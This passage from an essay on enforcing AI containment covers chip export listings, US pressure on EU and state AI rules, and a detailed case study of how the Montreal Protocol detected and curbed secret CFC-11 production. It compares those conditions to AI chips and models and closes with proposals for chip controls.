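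Listing Megaspeed earlier would have had some effect. Nvidia's halt in sales bound only Nvidia, while a listing binds every seller of controlled American goods, and press reports suggest that Megaspeed also bought from the server maker Aivres. McGuire argues that the listing now has essentially no effect on purchases of Nvidia chips, because BIS left out a designation that extends a listing to more foreign-made goods. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* disagrees, because another rule already covers advanced chips wherever they are made, and BIS will now presume that it should refuse Megaspeed a licence. The company may still be able to buy slower foreign chips and networking equipment. Malaysia's trade ministry has gone further than Washington in one respect by promising to advise the country's data centres not to provide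 space or services to any of the seven companies.

### American pressure on Brussels

A government may also hold back from enforcing its rules because another government threatens it. The companies most exposed to the EU's digital laws are mostly American, and the Trump administration treats fines against them as a trade dispute. In September 2025 the European Commission reportedly postponed a fine over Google's advertising business because its trade commissioner worried about American tariffs. It imposed the €2.95 billion fine a few days later.

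The argument resumed in July 2026, just before the AI Office gained its powers over general-purpose models. The Commission announced that it would fine Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest online platforms. Soares reports that Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price". Researchers and civil-society groups then wrote to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, urging her to use the new AI powers with confidence. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which helped organise the letter, expected the first three to six months to shape enforcement for years.

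Four of those months had passed by early December. The AI Office sent its first requests for information in August despite Trump's threat. The absence of any public fine so far is equally consistent with the regulator being frightened or being small and careful.

A better sign will be whether the Commission treats American companies differently from others. The French company Mistral signed the voluntary code of practice, as did OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Meta refused, and Elon Musk's X signed only the chapter on safety and security. If the AI Office asked hard questions of a Chinese or European developer but left Meta and X alone, trade would be the most likely reason.

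### Federal action against state AI laws

The federal government has also tried to stop American states from enforcing AI laws. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on such enforcement as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99–1 that July to remove it. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that he considers burdensome. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome. It also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with such laws.

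The administration argues that fifty sets of rules are hard to follow, especially for start-ups, and that AI is a national market. This is a reasonable argument for one federal law, but a weaker one for removing state laws before a federal law exists, because developers would have no binding safety rules in the meantime.

An executive order can't cancel a state law. Only Congress or a court that finds the law in conflict with federal law or the Constitution can do that. Congress does not appear to have passed a general ban on state AI laws by early December 2026, and California's SB 53 remains in force. California recommended stronger legislation in November, which suggests that the federal pressure has not worked there.

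Federal pressure may work better on states with less money and fewer lawyers. An attorney general has good reasons not to enforce an AI law if the Justice Department is likely to intervene in the case and winning could cost the state its broadband funds. Outsiders would have trouble noticing, because a state that has quietly decided not to enforce its law looks the same as one where every company complies. One clue would be that a state kept suing AI companies under its ordinary consumer protection law but never used its AI law.

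## A containment treaty that was enforced: the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol, which governments signed in September 1987, has ended nearly all use of the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. If other containment regimes fail because of weak duties, missed violations, small penalties and reluctant governments, this one should have avoided most of those problems.

The ozone layer filters out ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and damages crops. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam, would harm the ozone layer. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the layer over Antarctica.

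### How the treaty works

At first the treaty asked for fairly little. Industrialised countries had to halve their CFC use by 1998, and developing countries had about ten more years. It limits both production and consumption, which it defines as

consumption = production + imports − exports

A government can work this out from factory and customs records without counting refrigerators. Each chemical counts according to the damage it does per tonne compared with CFC-11, one of the most common CFCs. A tonne of CFC-113, a solvent, counts as 0.8 tonnes of CFC-11. Countries could therefore start with whichever CFCs were cheapest to replace.

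The parties can tighten these limits without renegotiating the treaty. If they can't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can decide, provided it includes most developing and most industrialised countries. The change takes effect about six months after official notice, and no parliament has to ratify it. Only adding a new chemical requires a formal amendment. In 1990 the parties replaced the 50% cut with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to the start of 1996. Developing countries had until 2010.

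Three expert panels advise the parties, one on science, one on environmental effects, and one, called TEAP, on technology and economics. TEAP's *Response to Decision XXXVII/2* (2026) lists employees of chemical makers such as Chemours among the members of its chemicals committee. These employees know things about factories that officials don't, but their employers have a stake in the advice.

Parties may not trade controlled chemicals with countries outside the treaty. As more countries joined, those outside lost suppliers and customers. Every member of the United Nations has ratified the treaty.

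Richer countries also pay poorer ones to switch, through the Multilateral Fund. China joined in 1991, the year after the parties agreed to set up the fund, and has received the largest share of the money, according to Yang (2024), in *China’s enforcement of international environmental agreements*. The fund had a record $965 million for 2024–2026. TEAP estimated that it would need $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion for the next three years, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million, according to VietnamPlus' *Ozone protection cuts Vietnam’s emissions by 260 million tonnes of CO2* (2026). That is 28% less than before and just over half of TEAP's lowest estimate.

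If a country falls behind, a committee of ten parties examines the case and usually agrees on a plan for catching up. The parties can also caution the country or suspend its rights under the treaty, including its right to trade in the chemicals. When Russia missed the 1996 deadline, for example, the parties restricted its CFC exports and tied foreign aid to regular progress reports. Donors then paid to close its factories, and production ended in December 2000, almost five years late. The parties still use the procedure. In November 2025 they adopted nine decisions the committee had proposed, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025).

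KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) puts the global phase-out of ozone-depleting substances at 99.5%. The ozone layer is also recovering. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO, 2026) ranks the 2025 Antarctic ozone hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The hole's ozone deficit peaked at 36.7 million tons, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990–2010. Weather affects the hole from year to year, so one good season proves little, but this one fits the longer trend.

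Some of the reduction would have happened without a treaty. The United States had banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978. But world use was growing again by the mid-1980s, so the treaty probably caused most of the reduction.

### How scientists found secret CFC-11 production

Countries had reported almost no CFC-11 production since 2006, and the worldwide ban took full effect in 2010. Old foam and cooling equipment would keep leaking the gas for decades, but more slowly each year. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) reported in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that emissions had risen instead.

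Their reasoning starts from the rate at which the atmosphere destroys CFC-11, about 1/57.5 of the total each year. If the concentration falls more slowly than that, new emissions must be making up the difference:

emissions = destruction − observed fall

From 2002 to 2012 the concentration of CFC-11 averaged about 248 parts per trillion, so destruction alone would have lowered it by about 4.3 a year. It fell by 2.1 ± 0.3. One part per trillion is roughly 24,000 tonnes, so the difference of 2.2 implies emissions of about 53,000 tonnes a year. By 2015–2017 the concentration was about 230, and destruction alone would have lowered it by 4.0 a year. It fell by only 1.0 ± 0.2, which implies emissions of about 72,000 tonnes a year. With a more careful model, Montzka and colleagues estimated 54,000 ± 3,000 tonnes a year for 2002–2012 and 67,000 ± 3,000 for 2014–2016, a rise of 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes,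 or about 25%.

Changes in the winds can also slow the fall in CFC-11's concentration, because sunlight destroys the gas only after it has risen into the stratosphere. Simulations suggested that the winds might explain up to half of the apparent rise in emissions. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also grown by 50%, which pointed to a source in the north. After 2012, autumn air samples from Mauna Loa in Hawaii that contained more CFC-11 also began to contain more of other industrial gases from eastern Asia. The source was probably new production rather than old foam, because the world's stock of foam would have had to leak twice as fast as it had 15 years earlier.

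Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, located much of the source with measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. The researchers explain in an article for Dialogue Earth that they used weather data to simulate how plumes of pollution travel, then worked out which pattern of emissions on the ground best matched the concentrations at the two stations. Eastern mainland China emitted 7,000 ± 3,000 tonnes a year more CFC-11 in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. This increase was about half of the global rise and came mostly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Nobody has located the rest, because few stations can pick up emissions from the remainder of Asia, Africa or South America.

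By then the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, had bought samples in China and found CFC-11 in the chemical mixtures that companies use to make foam. Yang reports that, according to the EIA, some foam makers went back to CFC-11 because its replacement, HCFC-141b, became more expensive after China began to phase it out in 2013. This may explain the rise after 2012, but UNEP's *CFC-11* dates the secret production to around 2007, well before the price increase.

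### The official response

At a treaty meeting in July 2018, the Chinese delegation dismissed the report by the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA) as "baseless accusations". But a record 60 parties sponsored a paper on the emissions, according to the EIA. Japan said it might be difficult to keep paying into the fund at the same level if recipient countries were still making CFC-11. By November China had acknowledged that its monitoring was "extremely weak".

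In UNEP's *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (2019), China reported that inspectors visited 1,172 companies in 2018 and 656 in 2019. After the first round, the authorities fined six companies a total of 1.4 million yuan, an average of about $34,000 each. They also shut down three secret factories, one of them behind a seafood-processing workshop, and destroyed about 43 tonnes of CFC-11.

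The government also monitored the supply of carbon tetrachloride, the raw material for CFC-11, which sixteen Chinese plants produced as a by-product. From June 2019 officials inspected all sixteen and required them to install meters that report their output. This was much easier than policing the foam industry, which consists of many small companies.

Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2021) estimated in *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* that emissions fell by 18,000 ± 6,000 tonnes in one year, to 52,000 ± 10,000 tonnes in 2019, similar to the level before the rise. Eastern China accounted for 60 ± 30% of the decline since 2014–2017.

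Enforcement in China probably caused much of the fall in CFC-11 emissions, but perhaps not all of it. In eastern China, emissions of two gases associated with making CFC-11 began to fall one to two years before those of CFC-11 itself, which suggests that production was already declining in 2017, before the first raids in July 2018. Investigators may also have missed most of the producers. EIA's Clare Perry, quoted by Cooling Post, pointed out that three small factories could not have made the 40,000 to 70,000 tonnes a year that the treaty's experts had estimated. The other producers presumably stopped because they or their customers expected officials to find them. If so, the campaign deterred far more production than it uncovered, even though the fines were small.

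The parties never formally blamed or penalised China. In Yang's view, China avoided this by acting quickly and reporting in detail what it had done. It also increased its domestic penalties in 2024.

### What the monitoring missed

Scientists announced the problem more than five years after emissions began to rise, and about eleven years after secret production may have started. One reason for the delay is that foam traps most of the gas during manufacture, so air measurements detect only part of what factories produce. UNEP estimates that undisclosed production totalled 320,000 to 700,000 tonnes between 2007 and 2019. Montzka and colleagues estimate that the illegal foam still held 90,000 to 725,000 tonnes at the start of 2020, which will leak out over decades. UNEP still expects only a small delay in the ozone layer's recovery.

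Researchers and campaigners, rather than the treaty's own institutions, found the violation. The Environmental Investigation Agency (2021) criticises the parties for relying on countries to report their own breaches and for not investing in regular monitoring. According to Yang, the parties set aside $400,000 in 2024 to study where new monitoring stations could go.

The parties now face a larger gap between reported and measured emissions. HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, is a by-product of making a common refrigerant. The treaty has covered HFCs since the Kigali Amendment of 2016, and it requires producers to destroy HFC-23 as far as practicable. Countries reported emissions of 1,003 tonnes in 2024. TEAP added other known sources and estimated 1,500 to 3,500 tonnes, but air measurements imply 14,000 ± 1,000. The unexplained emissions equal nearly half of the HFC-23 that countries say their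 factories generate. According to IISD, the gap was one of the more contentious subjects at the parties' meeting in November 2025. Air measurements can prove that a gas is being released, but they can't identify who is releasing it without enough stations near the source.

### Was it an easy case?

Sceptics can argue that the Montreal Protocol is weak evidence about enforcement because countries wanted to keep it anyway. Estimates from the 1980s support them. US Environmental Protection Agency figures, cited by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, put the cost of the controls to the United States at $21 billion. The benefits, mainly fewer deaths from skin cancer, came to about $1.4 trillion if the country acted alone and $3.6 trillion if others joined in. Such long-term estimates are rough, but even a 90% error would have left the benefits above the cost. A country has no reason to cheat, whatever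 its rivals do, when its own cuts are worth about 65 times what they cost.

Industry resistance also faded early. DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs and thought it could have substitutes ready in around five years if regulation created a market for them. American producers expected rules at home and preferred an international limit that would bind their foreign competitors too. In March 1988 DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs, and it could then sell the more expensive replacements.

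The treaty may have been easy for the United States to accept, but it took money and the threat of lost trade to make it universal. China and India each used few CFCs in the 1980s, so cutting back on their own would hardly have helped the ozone layer, but it would have made refrigerators more expensive for people who were just starting to buy them. Both countries joined after the parties had agreed to create the fund. The economist Scott Barrett has argued that the trade restrictions also did much to bring countries in.

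Individual companies had even less reason to comply. A foam maker in Shandong saved money by using CFC-11 and got almost none of the benefit of a healthier ozone layer. The fall in emissions after 2018 is therefore evidence that enforcement works on companies. It is weaker evidence that enforcement works on governments, since China gave up very little by shutting down a few secret factories, far less than it would give up by stopping work on advanced AI.

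### How AI compares

The conditions that helped the Montreal Protocol apply unevenly to AI, and chips come out better than models.

| Condition | Ozone-depleting chemicals | AI chips | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few producers | DuPont alone made about a quarter of all CFCs | TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors | Few companies train the best models, but anyone can copy open weights |
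| Substitutes | Available for most uses within years | None as good for training large models | None known with the same abilities and less danger |
| Industry support | Major producers backed an international limit | Chipmakers have resisted tracking rules, though Nvidia now tracks some chips | Developers accept some testing and reporting but compete to release models |
| Cost relative to benefit | Very low, even for a country acting alone | Billions of dollars in lost sales, for a disputed benefit | Threatens the developers' main business, for a disputed benefit |
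| Visible breaches | The gas spreads through the world's air | Large data centres are visible, but small ones are not | Copying and running a model leave no trace that outsiders can measure |
| Effect of stopping production | Old stocks leak away over decades | Existing chips wear out or become outdated | Existing copies can last indefinitely |

The most serious difference is probably that DuPont could sell substitutes for CFCs, whereas an AI company would have nothing comparable to sell if training larger models were banned. A chip manufacturer would be in a position partly like DuPont's if it learned to build reliable location checks into its chips before its rivals did, because it would then have a commercial reason to support a law requiring them.

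The benefits of containing AI are also harder to estimate than those of containing CFCs were. By 1988 scientists had measured the damage to the ozone layer and had strong evidence that CFCs caused it. Governments still disagree about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, so they can't agree on how much preventing one is worth.

### What chip controls could borrow

China's checks on carbon tetrachloride suggest watching an ingredient that few companies make. For AI chips, high-bandwidth memory is a good candidate because it has only three suppliers. An Nvidia H200 carries six stacks of it, so 600,000 stacks should be enough for about 100,000 chips. If the chip's designer had registered only 80,000, inspectors would know to ask about the other 20,000. Some stacks are defective or sit in warehouses, so a small gap would be weak evidence of unregistered chips.

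This comparison could partly replace the air measurements, since it would reveal missing chips even if the owner never declared them. It has the same weakness as the HFC-23 figures, because it would show how many chips were missing but not where they were. Unlike the air measurements over Hawaii, it would also depend on people keeping the register honestly.

A trade rule for advanced chips could work much like the one for CFCs. The United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands control most of the supply chain, and they could sell only to countries that accept inspections. But the main CFC producers joined the Montreal Protocol early. China already makes its own AI chips, and shutting it out gives it more reason to improve them.

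The treaty's adjustment procedure would suit compute thresholds, which need frequent changes. The members of an AI agreement could let a qualified majority lower a threshold within six months without asking every legislature to approve the change. The United States and China would surely both insist on a veto, but two governments can still agree on a new threshold much faster than their legislatures can ratify a new treaty.

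Ten Chinese refrigerant producers also set up a hotline that pays 50,000 to 500,000 yuan for reports of illegal production. They had a commercial interest because illegal CFC-11 competed with legal products. Cloud companies that buy their chips legally could fund a similar hotline.

A fund would help in countries such as Malaysia, where local officials with few resources have to find smuggled chips. The Multilateral Fund's new budget is about $232 million a year, almost as much as BIS had for all its work in fiscal 2026. Donors could make the money depend on results, as Japan hinted in 2018, but that would give them little influence over the United States or China, which can pay for their own inspectors.
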